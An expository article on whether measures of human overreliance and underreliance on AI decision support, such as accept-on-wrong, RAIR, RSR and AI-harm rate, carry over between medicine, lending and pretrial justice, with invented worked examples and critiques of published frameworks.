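# Whether measures of reliance and harm carry over between domains of AI decision support

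## The question and the measures it concerns

AI decision support is software that recommends a decision to a person who still has to make it. Radiologists use it to read scans, banks to assess loan applications, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. The software is sometimes wrong, so its users have to judge case by case whether to take the advice. They can err by following the AI when it is wrong (overreliance) or by rejecting it when it is right (underreliance). Researchers have devised many measures of both errors and of the harm they cause. Most have tested their measures in a single domain, a field of decisions with its own tasks, professionals, rules and outcomes.

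*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer on her own but misses it because she follows wrong advice from an AI. A similar error could happen in lending. A loan officer is about to reject an applicant who cannot afford the loan, but approves it because the bank's model recommends approval, and the borrower defaults. Both people gave up a right answer for a wrong one, but it is unclear whether a hospital and a bank with the same score on a measure of reliance, such as the share of wrong advice that a person follows, would have the same problem.

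Measures of reliance and harm may not carry over between domains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that people over-rely on automated advice, in medical diagnosis among other settings, and adds that the size and persistence of this "automation bias" appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The user's experience may also matter. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites earlier work in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise a first diagnosis when a decision support system contradicted it.

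### Lee's question and his four families of measures

In *From Accuracy to Readiness* (2026), Min Hun Lee asks, "Which reliance and harm metrics generalize across domains?" He is looking for measures that are robust to differences in task context, expertise and institutional setting. He leaves the question open and describes his own framework as a starting point that still needs validation in specific domains.

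Lee sorts existing measures into four families. Outcome measures assess the quality of the final decision by how much more accurate the person is with the AI than without it, and by how many errors the pair made although one of the two had been right. Reliance measures describe how the person used the advice, such as how often she accepted it when it was wrong. Safety and harm measures cover cases that went badly or nearly did: right decisions that turned wrong after the advice, high-risk cases in which the person overrode a wrong recommendation, and decisions that somebody later reversed or escalated. Learning measures track behaviour over time, for instance whether a user who has learned to spot the AI's mistakes can still do so in a later session or with a new version of the model.

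The families overlap. Lee puts the reliance slope (how much more often a person agrees with the AI when it is right than when it is wrong) under learning in the body of his paper and mainly under reliance in the appendix. The families also do not cover everything of value to a user. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), a critique of how researchers evaluate AI in clinics, argues that measures of trust, reliance, acceptance and task accuracy miss other benefits a system can bring to clinicians.

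### The two-stage protocol and the decision trace

To tell whether advice changed a decision, researchers have to know what the person would have decided alone. They usually find this out with the two-stage protocol, which comes from research on human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants read a hotel review and judged whether it was genuine or fake. They then saw the AI's verdict and could keep or change their answer. Each participant did this for 16 reviews.

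Every case has a decision trace with four entries. In Lee's notation, these are the first decision *h*₀, the AI's advice *a*, the final decision *h*₁ and the correct answer *y*. For the misled physician, *h*₀ and *y* are "cancer", while *a* and *h*₁ are "no cancer".

Schemmer and colleagues point out that without *h*₀, the person's own prediction, nobody can tell whether a person who agrees with the AI followed it or already thought the same. They also see an ethical difference between an AI leading a competent person into an error and an AI wrongly advising someone who would have erred anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives another reason to collect the person's prediction. Researchers can use it to compare the actual result with the best result anyone could have reached by combining what the person knew with the information in the AI's recommendation.

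Some studies use a concurrent protocol, in which the case and the advice appear together, so they yield no *h*₀ and cannot measure switching. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a sequential protocol and four used a concurrent one, with some using both. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, list the sequential protocol among three techniques that earlier researchers had tested as ways to *reduce* overreliance, since people who commit to an answer first have already thought about the case. A two-stage study may therefore understate overreliance in a workplace where the advice is on the screen from the start. The order of work also affects accuracy, and the effect varies by task. Cabitza and Campagner compared protocols across four kinds of medical examination and found the traditional one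 most effective only for ECGs, not for MRI, X-ray or endoscopy.

The correct answer can be as hard to obtain as the first decision. Lee notes that it may arrive late or be expensive, and suggests sampling or using proxies such as the rate of disagreement. Lending has a harder problem, which statisticians call selective labels, because repayment can be observed only for loans that the bank granted. If the officer had refused a creditworthy applicant on the AI's advice, the trace would have no *y*.

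### Seven measures

In the formulas below, *n*( ) is the number of cases that meet the condition in brackets, and *N* is the total number of cases.

| Measure | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Share of all cases in which the final decision matches the advice | *n*(*h*₁ = *a*) / *N* |
| Switch fraction | Share of all cases in which the person changes the first decision after seeing the advice | *n*(*h*₁ ≠ *h*₀) / *N* |
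| Accept-on-wrong | Share of cases with wrong advice in which the final decision matches that advice | *n*(*a* ≠ *y* and *h*₁ = *a*) / *n*(*a* ≠ *y*) |
| Reliance slope | Rate of agreement when the AI is right, minus the rate when it is wrong | *n*(*a* = *y* and *h*₁ = *a*) / *n*(*a* = *y*) − accept-on-wrong |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Among cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switches to the right answer | *n*(*h*₀ ≠ *y*, *a* = *y*, *h*₁ = *y*) / *n*(*h*₀ ≠ *y*, *a* = *y*) |
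| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Among cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer | *n*(*h*₀ = *y*, *a* ≠ *y*, *h*₁ = *y*) / *n*(*h*₀ = *y*, *a* ≠ *y*) |
| AI-harm rate | Share of all cases in which a right first decision becomes wrong after the advice | *n*(*h*₀ = *y*, *h*₁ ≠ *y*) / *N* |

Agreement and the switch fraction are calculated without *y*, so they measure how much a person goes along with the AI but not whether she should have. The reliance slope accounts for correctness. Someone who accepts every recommendation agrees 100% of the time in both conditions, so her slope is zero. RAIR and RSR, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced, each range from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to follow the AI would score 1 on both.

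Lee describes the AI-harm rate as covering cases where the AI *causes* a right decision to become wrong. But his formula does not include *a* and is the same as the one he gives for "changed to wrong" under reliance, so it also counts a person who made the right decision, heard the AI confirm it, and switched to a wrong one anyway.

Studies calculate the "switch fraction" in different ways. Lee divides the number of changed decisions by all cases, whereas He and colleagues divide the cases in which a participant moved to the AI's answer by the cases in which the two had first disagreed. Raees and Papangelis describe the measure in their text as the percentage of decisions that users change, but in their appendix they divide by initial disagreements only. The gap between the versions can be large. In the experiment by He and colleagues, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions,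 with average agreement of 0.665 and an average switch fraction of 0.453. If participants never abandoned advice they had agreed with from the start, those averages imply that they initially disagreed with the AI in roughly 61% of cases and moved to its answer in about 28% of all cases, compared with 45% of the cases in which they had first disagreed.

That experiment also shows how RAIR and RSR can add to measures of agreement and switching. Participants who had underestimated their own performance and those who had judged it accurately had similar rates of agreement (0.70 and 0.69) and switching (0.50 and 0.53), but their RSR differed widely (0.67 and 0.41). The underestimators followed the AI about as often but more often kept a right answer when the advice was wrong. The RSR figures rest on very few decisions per person, because only two of the six questions in the batch carried wrong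 advice.

### Three views of the same case

The first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight possible traces. Raees and Papangelis list all eight with the label each receives under three views of appropriate reliance, as do Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. The last column adds invented counts for a person who makes 100 yes-or-no decisions.

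| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | (excluded) | Detrimental reliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | (excluded) | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance | 7 |
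| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance | 8 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | (excluded) | Detrimental under-reliance | 1 |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | (excluded) | Beneficial reliance | 60 |

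The traditional view ignores the decision a person made before receiving the AI's advice. A person who was wrong, received wrong advice and stayed wrong counts as over-relying, although the AI changed nothing. For Casolin and colleagues, the view's main problem is that it cannot separate reliance from an outcome that would have occurred without the AI.

Schemmer and colleagues designed the appropriateness view to avoid that. It covers only the four traces in which either the person's first decision or the AI's advice is correct, but not both. They exclude the other traces for two reasons. When the first decision, the advice and the final decision are all the same, an observer can't tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. When the final decision differs from both the first decision and the advice, they doubt that this should be called reliance.

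The dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps all eight traces and sorts them by whether the technology's pull on the person did good or harm. Its vocabulary can trip up a reader who comes from the other two. Someone who drops a wrong diagnosis for the AI's right one shows "appropriate reliance" on the traditional view and "correct AI reliance" on the appropriateness view, and here the same act is "beneficial over-reliance". The view also has its own statistics, which are odds ratios. For automation bias, Casolin and colleagues give the formula

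[*D* / (*N* − *D*)] ÷ [*B* / (*N* − *B*)]

where *D* is the number of cases in which the person gave up a right decision for wrong advice, and *B* the number in which she stood by it. A value above 1 means that the harmful pull prevailed. The invented record has *D* = 5 and *B* = 8, which gives about 0.61. A parallel ratio for "detrimental algorithmic aversion" sets the cases in which the person clung to a wrong decision against those in which she accepted the correction (7 and 12 here, for a ratio of 0.55).

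On the seven measures, the same person has agreement of 83%, a switch fraction of 19%, accept-on-wrong of 55%, a reliance slope of 0.35, RAIR of 63%, RSR of 62% and an AI-harm rate of 6%. Accept-on-wrong is much higher than the AI-harm rate partly because it includes cases in which she was wrong before seeing the advice. She ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 11 of 20 cases, but she had already been wrong in six of those. In the other five, she switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Those five cases are 5% of all her decisions, 16% of her initial disagreements with the AI (the denominator Raees and Papangelis use for "over-reliance"), and 38% of the 13 cases in which she could have made such a switch, which is one minus RSR.

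Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate, in terms of performance, when the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone. She was right 74 times unaided, the AI was right 80 times, and the two together were right 81 times. She meets this standard even though she followed more than half of the AI's wrong advice, so it would be hasty to conclude that she relies on it badly.

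### Trust and reliance

Reliance is a behaviour that an observer can identify from a record of what the person did. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the system will help in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Either can occur without the other. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank customer who does not trust the adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. A customer who does trust the adviser may still decide that a piece of advice is mistaken.

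People's reported trust in an AI often doesn't match how much they rely on it. Lee, summarising earlier experiments, writes that people under time pressure or organisational expectations may report low trust but still follow the AI. In the hotel-review experiment, half of the 200 participants saw the AI's verdict with the words that had led to it highlighted. Their RAIR was 39%, against 30% for the others, but average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale. The difference in RAIR is only just significant (p = 0.05), so it is weak evidence, but a researcher using only the trust questionnaire would have missed it.

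Terminology also obscures this distinction. Raees and Papangelis note that some researchers call the behaviour "demonstrated trust", so a paper with "trust" in its title may report agreement rates. Readers can tell what was measured only from the methods section.

### Four things that "generalise" can mean

A claim that a measure generalises may mean only that researchers can compute its formula in the new domain. Lee makes this kind of claim when he writes that his four families apply across a wide range of decision-support settings, with clinical triage as his example. The claim is hard to dispute when the trace is complete, but traces are often incomplete, as with the refused loan, and some tasks do not fit the formulas at all. Raees and Papangelis observe that most studies involve classification with a fixed correct answer, which the output of generative AI often lacks.

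A stronger claim is that the measure captures the same thing in both domains. Psychometricians call this measurement invariance, which means that equal scores stand for equal amounts of the same thing in different groups or settings. Suppose a physician accepts wrong advice because it convinces her, and a loan officer accepts it because the bank makes him justify every override in writing. Both might have an accept-on-wrong of 30%, but the physician's would reflect persuasion and the officer's would reflect compliance, so training that helped the physician might not help the officer.

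Another claim is that values and thresholds are comparable across domains, so that an RSR of 0.7 is as good in lending as in radiology, or one limit on accept-on-wrong could serve both. This requires the measure to mean the same thing in both domains and the same level to be acceptable in both. Whether a level is acceptable depends partly on how much damage an error does. Schemmer and colleagues decline to set a general level and say that different values of RAIR and RSR may be appropriate for different tasks. Lee assumes comparability by measuring "transfer" as the absolute difference between a metric's values on tasks A and B. A difference of zero is evidence of consistent reliance only if both values lie on the same scale.

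Finally, a measure may generalise in the sense that it predicts outcomes or ranks systems correctly wherever people use it. If radiologists score lower on accept-on-wrong with one interface than with a second, and also miss fewer cancers with the first, the measure has ranked the two correctly for radiology. It would generalise if the same held for loan officers and bad loans. The raw values need not be comparable, since loan officers might score higher than radiologists with both interfaces and still do better with the same one. A bank choosing between two products needs only the ranking, whereas a regulator who wants a single limit for every sector needs comparable values.

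## Why the same reliance score can mean different things

Two domains can produce different reliance scores even when people treat the AI's advice in the same way. Most reliance measures depend partly on how often the person and the AI are right, and these base rates differ between domains. Behaviour may also differ between a real hospital and a real bank, so comparing their scores cannot separate its effect from that of the base rates. An invented example isolates the effect of the base rates by holding behaviour fixed.

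### One habit in two domains

Suppose a person makes yes-or-no decisions under the two-stage protocol. When the AI agrees with her first answer, she keeps it. When the AI disagrees, she switches to its answer 40% of the time, whoever is right. In domain A, the AI is right in 90% of cases and the person, working alone, in 70%. In domain B, the two rates are reversed. Their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to fail on the cases she gets wrong.

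Suppose that in domain A a decision-maker is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, both are right in 630 (0.7 × 0.9) and both are wrong in 30 (0.3 × 0.1). They disagree in the other 340, where the AI is right in 270 and she is right in 70. If she switches to the AI's answer in 40% of each group, she corrects 108 wrong answers and changes 28 right answers to wrong ones. Domain B also has 340 disagreements, but she is right in 270 of them, so the same switching rate would correct only 28 wrong answers and change 108 right answers to wrong ones.

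| First answer and advice | What she does | Cases in A | Cases in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Keeps her answer | 630 | 630 |
| She is wrong, the AI is right | Switches to the right answer | 108 | 28 |
| She is wrong, the AI is right | Keeps the wrong answer | 162 | 42 |
| She is right, the AI is wrong | Keeps the right answer | 42 | 162 |
| She is right, the AI is wrong | Switches to the wrong answer | 28 | 108 |
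| Both wrong | Keeps her answer | 30 | 30 |

These counts give the following scores.

| Measure | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy with the AI | 78% | 82% |
| Agreement | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| Switch fraction | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Accept-on-wrong | 58% | 46% |
| Reliance slope | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| AI-harm rate | 2.8% | 10.8% |
| RAIR | 40% | 40% |
| RSR | 60% | 60% |

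In domain A, the AI gives wrong advice in 100 cases, and her final answer matches it in 58 (58%): 28 in which she switched and 30 in which she was already wrong. In domain B, her final answer matches the wrong advice in 138 of 300 cases (46%). Judged by accept-on-wrong alone, she would seem more gullible in A. But her AI-harm rate is almost four times as high in B, because she has more right answers to lose there and the AI gives her more wrong advice. With the AI's help, her accuracy rises by eight percentage points in A and falls by eight in B.

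Agreement and the switch fraction each stay the same in this example only because swapping the two accuracies leaves the number of disagreements unchanged. If she and the AI were each right 90% of the time, they would disagree in 180 cases instead of 340. Her switch fraction would then fall to 7.2% and her agreement would rise to 89.2%, even though she would still switch in the same share of disagreements.

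RAIR and RSR carry over here because each holds fixed whether the user's first answer and the advice were right. The switch fraction calculated over initial disagreements also carries over, at 40% in both domains. Accept-on-wrong holds fixed only that the advice was wrong, so it also counts cases in which the user's first answer was already wrong. The share of those cases depends on how accurate she is without help.

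### What moves the other scores

Let *p* be the person's accuracy alone, *m* the accuracy of the AI model and *s* the share of disagreements in which she switches. With two answers and independent errors, the scores follow from these three numbers:

- accept-on-wrong = 1 − *p*(1 − *s*)
- reliance slope = (2*p* − 1)(1 − *s*)
- AI-harm rate = *p*(1 − *m*)*s*
- change in accuracy = *s*(*m* − *p*)

The formulas for accept-on-wrong and the reliance slope do not include the AI's accuracy. A hospital could replace its AI with a much better one and see no change in either score, as long as its staff kept relying on the AI in the same way. Both scores would change if the hospital hired more skilled staff.

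This is a problem for the usual reading of the reliance slope. Lee writes that "higher values indicate better calibration", meaning a better match between how far people follow the AI and whether it is right. But the person in the example cannot tell good advice from bad, and her slope is still twice as high in B as in A. If she ignored the AI, her slope would rise to 0.40 in A and 0.80 in B, even though in A she would lose the eight points of accuracy that the AI had given her. Even a person who resolved every disagreement correctly would have a slope of only 0.70 in A and 0.90 in B, because she would still agree with the AI whenever both were wrong. A slope of 0.6 is therefore close to the maximum in A, but in B it is lower than the slope she would get by ignoring the AI.

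The formulas assume independent errors, but a blurred scan may well mislead both the radiologist and the software. Suppose that in domain A both are wrong in 60 cases instead of 30, while each keeps the same overall accuracy. Accept-on-wrong rises from 58% to 76%, and the slope drops from 0.24 to 0.08. The AI-harm rate falls from 2.8% to 1.6%, because there are fewer cases in which the radiologist's first answer is right and the advice is wrong. Her RAIR and RSR stay at 40% and 60%, and her final accuracy is still 78%. Overreliance therefore appears to increase while harm appears to decrease, even though she has done nothing differently.

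### Where RAIR and RSR stop carrying over

So far RAIR and RSR have stayed the same across domains because the person switches at the same rate in every disagreement. But some real disagreements contain evidence that shows which side is right, such as a payslip that contradicts the income figure in the AI's summary of a loan application. Suppose the person always resolves these correctly and switches to the AI's answer in 40% of the rest, as before. If half of the disagreements in A contain such evidence, both when the AI is right and when she is, her RAIR there is 70% and her RSR is 80%. If only a tenth of those in B do, the figures are 46% and 64%. Her scores are lower in B because fewer disagreements there contain such evidence, even though her skill and habit are the same. A gap in RAIR between radiologists and loan officers could likewise come from differences between the scans and the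 applications.

Tasks with more than two possible answers raise a different problem. In a yes-or-no task, a person who gives up her first answer has to adopt the AI's. With four possible diagnoses, she may decide after the AI disagrees that she was wrong, without accepting the AI's answer. Suppose she still gives up her first answer in 40% of disagreements, but adopts the AI's answer in only three-quarters of those cases and chooses another diagnosis in the rest. Her RAIR falls to 30%, while her RSR stays at 60%.

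When a task has more than two possible answers, she and the AI can also disagree while both being wrong, and neither RAIR nor RSR covers those cases. If each is right half the time on a four-answer task, and the wrong answers are spread evenly, those cases make up a quarter of all disagreements. The two measures would then cover only three-quarters of the times she had to choose.

When the advice is on the screen from the start, people give no first answer, so a researcher might try to estimate RAIR and RSR from the accuracy of a separate group that works without the AI. This works in domain A if errors are independent. Dividing the share of wrong advice that she rejects (42%) by the unaided group's accuracy (70%) gives the correct RSR of 60%. With the correlated errors described above, the same calculation gives 34%, although the true RSR is still 60%. The method also assumes that people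 look at a case the same way when they can see the AI's verdict, which they may not.

### Whether 40% is too much or too little

Even where RAIR and RSR carry over between domains, they describe what a person does when she disagrees with the AI but not whether she is making a mistake. Suppose her RAIR is 40% in two domains. If she would do best to always accept the AI's answer in a disagreement in domain A and never accept it in domain B, then 40% is far too low in A and far too high in B.

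*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo and colleagues, provides the missing standard. It starts from a conflict between two common ways of diagnosing reliance. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, she seems to be following it too little. Yet researchers who count errors case by case have often traced most of the loss to wrong advice that people accepted, which looks like following it too much. In Domain A, for example, the person would gain by following the AI more often, even though an accept-on-wrong of 58% looks like overreliance.

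Guo and colleagues treat the person's first answer and the AI's answer as two recommendations, between which she has to choose. They define her reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when the two differ, which is 40% in both domains. They then compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker who has the same information, knows how reliable each recommendation is in each kind of case, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. The comparison uses four quantities:

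- The *rational baseline* is the payoff from the better of two fixed policies: always using the person's answer or always using the AI's.
- The *rational benchmark* is the payoff that the rational decision-maker would get by choosing case by case.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best payoff open to a rational decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but may choose in which cases to do so.
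- *Behavioural performance* is the payoff that the real person achieved.

The reliance loss is the gap between the rational benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark, which is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and behavioural performance, which is the performance lost by following the AI in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the rational benchmark, which is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two recommendations.

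In the original example, the disagreements are indistinguishable, so the rational decision-maker can only apply the same policy to all of them. The ideal reliance level is 100% in A and 0% in B, so 40% reliance is under-reliance in A and over-reliance in B. Baseline and benchmark are both 90% in each domain, and because the distance between them is zero, the normalised losses are undefined.

The framework becomes more informative when the person has some clue to work with. Suppose that in domain A a visible feature, such as a blurred image, marks 60 of the 70 disagreements in which the AI is wrong and 30 of the 270 in which it is right. The rational decision-maker keeps her own answer in the marked cases and takes the AI's in the others. In domain B, some other feature marks 60 of the 70 disagreements in which the AI is right and 30 of the 270 in which it is wrong, so she does the reverse.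 The real person ignores the clue in both domains and switches 40% of the time as before. If each right answer is worth the same, the results are:

| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Rational benchmark | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Ideal reliance level | 73.5% | 26.5% |
| Mis-reliant benchmark (at 40% reliance) | 82.5% | 88.8% |
| Behavioural performance | 78.0% | 82.0% |
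| Reliance loss, in percentage points | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Discrimination loss, in percentage points | 4.5 | 6.8 |

Most of her loss in A comes from following the AI too rarely, and most of her loss in B comes from following it in the wrong cases. An employer in A should persuade her to accept the advice more often, while one in B would do more good by teaching her to recognise the marked cases. Her RAIR and RSR would not show this difference because they are identical in the two domains.

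Real experiments show similar contrasts. Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that always following its advice would have beaten nearly every group, and even a rational decision-maker would have gained little by also using the participants' own answers. Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI together can outperform either alone.

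They also reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. Participants followed it more often than was ideal, but this barely reduced their performance. Nearly all of their loss came from misjudging which questions to follow it on, so making them more sceptical in general would not have fixed the problem.

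Measuring losses in terms of payoffs prevents another misreading. If neither the person nor the AI has any information about the answer, every level of reliance does equally badly. A score that measured only the distance from an ideal level could then show a large error even though the error did not lower the payoff.

The framework requires a lot of data. Researchers need the person's first answer, the advice, the correct answer, the information the person saw in each case, and a rule that assigns a value to each outcome. If the rule ignores that one kind of error is worse than another, the benchmark will be wrong. The framework also allows only a choice between two recommendations, so it does not fit a loan officer who can settle on an amount between her own figure and the AI's.

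The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is nearly unique, as with written reviews. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper bound by treating the collected data as the complete truth about each case, which in effect lets the rational decision-maker see who turned out to be right. In the two invented domains, this would put the benchmark at 97%, because at least one of the two answers is right in 970 cases. They obtain a lower bound by grouping similar cases and checking the result on data they held back. Their main results use the upper bound, so some of the discrimination loss they report may be errors nobody could have foreseen, but they report that their conclusions held when they grouped the cases.

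Dividing by the possible gain also doesn't put all domains on one scale. In the table, that gain is three percentage points, so a reliance loss of 10.5 points becomes 3.5. If the clue were weaker and the possible gain only one point, similar behaviour would produce a figure several times as large. The division works well for comparing two interfaces on one task, where the possible gain is usually about the same for both. But in a comparison between a hospital and a bank, a small difference in how useful the clue is can produce a large difference in the score.

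### What an adherence rate allows

Many studies and most workplaces don't record the answers people give before seeing the AI's advice, which Guo and colleagues require. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) use three figures that are easier to obtain: the AI's accuracy, the accuracy of the final decisions, and adherence, their term for the agreement rate. They assume yes-or-no decisions and advice shown from the start. They argue that many real decisions are made this way, and that people asked for a first answer may cling to it.

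Their central result is that the same adherence rate can produce a range of accuracies. Suppose an AI is right in seven of ten cases and a person follows it in seven. If she follows the seven right recommendations and overrides the three wrong ones, her accuracy is 100%. If she instead overrides three right recommendations, her accuracy is 40%. In general, with adherence *A* and AI accuracy *m* as fractions, final accuracy lies between |*A* + *m* − 1| and 1 − |*A* − *m*|.

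The person's adherence is 79.6% in both invented domains. In domain A, her accuracy can therefore be anywhere from 69.6% to 89.6%, so she cannot match the AI's 90% however well she picks the cases to override. Schoeffer and colleagues show that beating the AI requires an adherence above 2*m* − 1, where *m* is the AI's accuracy. This threshold is 80% in domain A but only 40% in domain B. A person who overrides a very accurate AI fairly often therefore cannot improve on it.

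This approach can miss harm, as domain B shows. Her final accuracy there is 82% and the AI's is 70%. Schoeffer and colleagues call this "complementarity" because the final decisions are better than the AI's alone. But she would have scored 90% without the AI. A bank that had never recorded its officers' unaided decisions could conclude from these figures that the system was helping, when it was making those decisions worse.

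Together, the three figures determine how often the person followed right advice, followed wrong advice, overrode right advice and overrode wrong advice. In domain A, these shares are 73.8%, 5.8%, 16.2% and 4.2% of all cases. The advice was wrong in 10% of cases, so accept-on-wrong is 5.8 divided by 10, or 58%. A reader can therefore calculate accept-on-wrong and the reliance slope from many published papers that never mention them, provided that the task had two possible answers. RAIR, RSR and the AI-harm rate cannot be calculated without the first answers.

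Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, *Q*. It measures where the final accuracy falls in the range that the adherence rate allows, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. They write that *Q* is independent of the AI's accuracy and so permits comparisons between studies. But the AI's accuracy affects *Q* because it helps to set both ends of the range, and the invented person has a *Q* of 0.42 in A and 0.79 in B. Even someone who followed 79.6% of recommendations at random could expect about 0.20 in A and 0.30 in B. Elsewhere in the paper, Schoeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their visual framework is limited in comparing studies whose AIs differ in accuracy.

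This affects one of their own comparisons. They calculate a *Q* of 0.29 for a group that received static explanations in one experiment and 0.53 for a group without explanations in another, and suggest that the tasks or the participants' backgrounds may explain the gap. But the AI was right 67.4% of the time for the first group and 57.1% for the second, and the groups followed it in 85.9% and 59.6% of cases. Following advice at random at those rates would have produced scores of about 0.33 and 0.43. These differences in AI accuracy and reliance rates therefore account for roughly 0.10 of the 0.24 gap, without any difference in skill. The rest arises because the first group did slightly worse than chance and the second somewhat better.

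*Q* is more useful for comparing two interfaces that give the same advice. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow half of the recommendations of an AI that is right 70% of the time, and who cannot tell good advice from bad. One kind of explanation lowers their adherence to 30%, but all the advice they still follow is right, and *Q* is 1. Another kind raises their adherence to 90%, but every override is a mistake, and *Q* is 0. Both raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, so the two explanations would look equally good if only accuracy were reported.

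Small tests can also mislead, because a person may outperform the AI by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if the AI is right in seven of ten cases and a person follows seven of its ten recommendations, picked at random, she will still be more accurate than the AI 18.3% of the time.

### When more reliance helps in one domain and hurts in another

A recent experiment shows that people can become more willing to follow an AI without getting better at spotting its errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 participants judged the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from each source separately. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed, so agreement did not make the advice more likely to be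 correct. Yet participants who could see that the sources agreed followed the advice more often, including when it was wrong. Seeing the sources disagree did not change participants' decisions.

The value of such an interface depends on whether the AI or the person is more accurate, because the change in accuracy is *s*(*m* − *p*). Suppose it raised the switching rate in the invented domains from 40% to 60%. Accuracy would rise from 78% to 82% in A and fall from 82% to 78% in B. In both domains, RAIR would rise and RSR would fall by 20 points. The effect on behaviour would carry over, but a designer who had tested the interface only in A would be wrong to recommend it for B.

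Asking people to answer before they see the AI's assessment may also have different effects on how often they follow the AI and how well they choose when to follow it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants estimated whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's assessment at once, while others first gave their own. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, participants who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Schoeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in another team's experiment, in which people classified everyday images. Answering first brought adherence closer to the AI's accuracy, which they treat as the ideal rate, but made the final decisions less accurate.

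The agreement between two different methods and two unrelated tasks is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. Guo and colleagues' framework defines the reliance level by comparison with a participant's own initial answer, and the participants who saw the re-arrest assessment at once gave no such answer. The image task had more than two possible answers, and in such tasks the formulas of Schoeffer and colleagues cannot distinguish right overrides from wrong ones.

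## What counts as harm in medicine, lending and justice

A decision can be wrong without hurting anyone. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians rated how much harm 259 wrong next steps could do to a patient. They classed 13 as harmless and the rest from mild harm to death. In the AI-harm rate, every spoiled decision counts the same, however severe the harm. A radiologist who follows wrong advice and orders an unneeded second scan adds as much to the rate as one who follows wrong advice and misses a cancer.

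The rate also leaves out some people who are hurt. Suppose a doctor's first plan omits an urgent test, the AI recommends it, and she ignores the advice. Her patient may suffer, but the AI-harm rate stays the same because her first decision was already wrong. Lee counts such cases under a separate measure, "missed help".

Lee also proposes a near-miss rate, which is the number of high-risk cases in which the advice was wrong but the final decision was right, divided by the total number of cases. He gives no rule for which cases are high-risk, so each field has to set its own. A hospital might count every suspected cancer as high-risk, and a bank every loan above a certain amount.

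Lee describes the measure as a proportion of high-risk cases, but his formula divides by all cases, so the result also depends on the share of cases labelled high-risk. Suppose a hospital labels 500 of 1,000 cases high-risk and a bank labels 50 of 1,000. In both places the AI is wrong in a fifth of the high-risk cases, and the staff still decide correctly in half of those cases. The formula gives 5% for the hospital and 0.5% for the bank, whereas dividing by high-risk cases gives 10% for both.

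Even within one hospital, a rise in the near-miss rate is hard to interpret, because the staff may be catching more of the AI's errors or the AI may be making more errors. The formula also leaves out the first decision, so it counts a near miss even when a radiologist never considered following the wrong advice.

### Who bears the harm and who records it

| | Medicine | Lending | Pretrial release |
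|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm | The patient | The lender, a borrower who cannot repay, or a creditworthy applicant whom the lender refuses | A defendant held without need, or the victim of an offence after release |
| How people grade severity | Clinical scales from no harm to death | Money lost | Length of detention; seriousness of the new offence |
| When the outcome appears | Within minutes or after years | Over the life of the loan, if the lender grants it | Before the case ends, if the court releases the defendant |
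| Who records it | Clinicians, hospitals and device manufacturers | The lender, and customers who complain | Courts and police |

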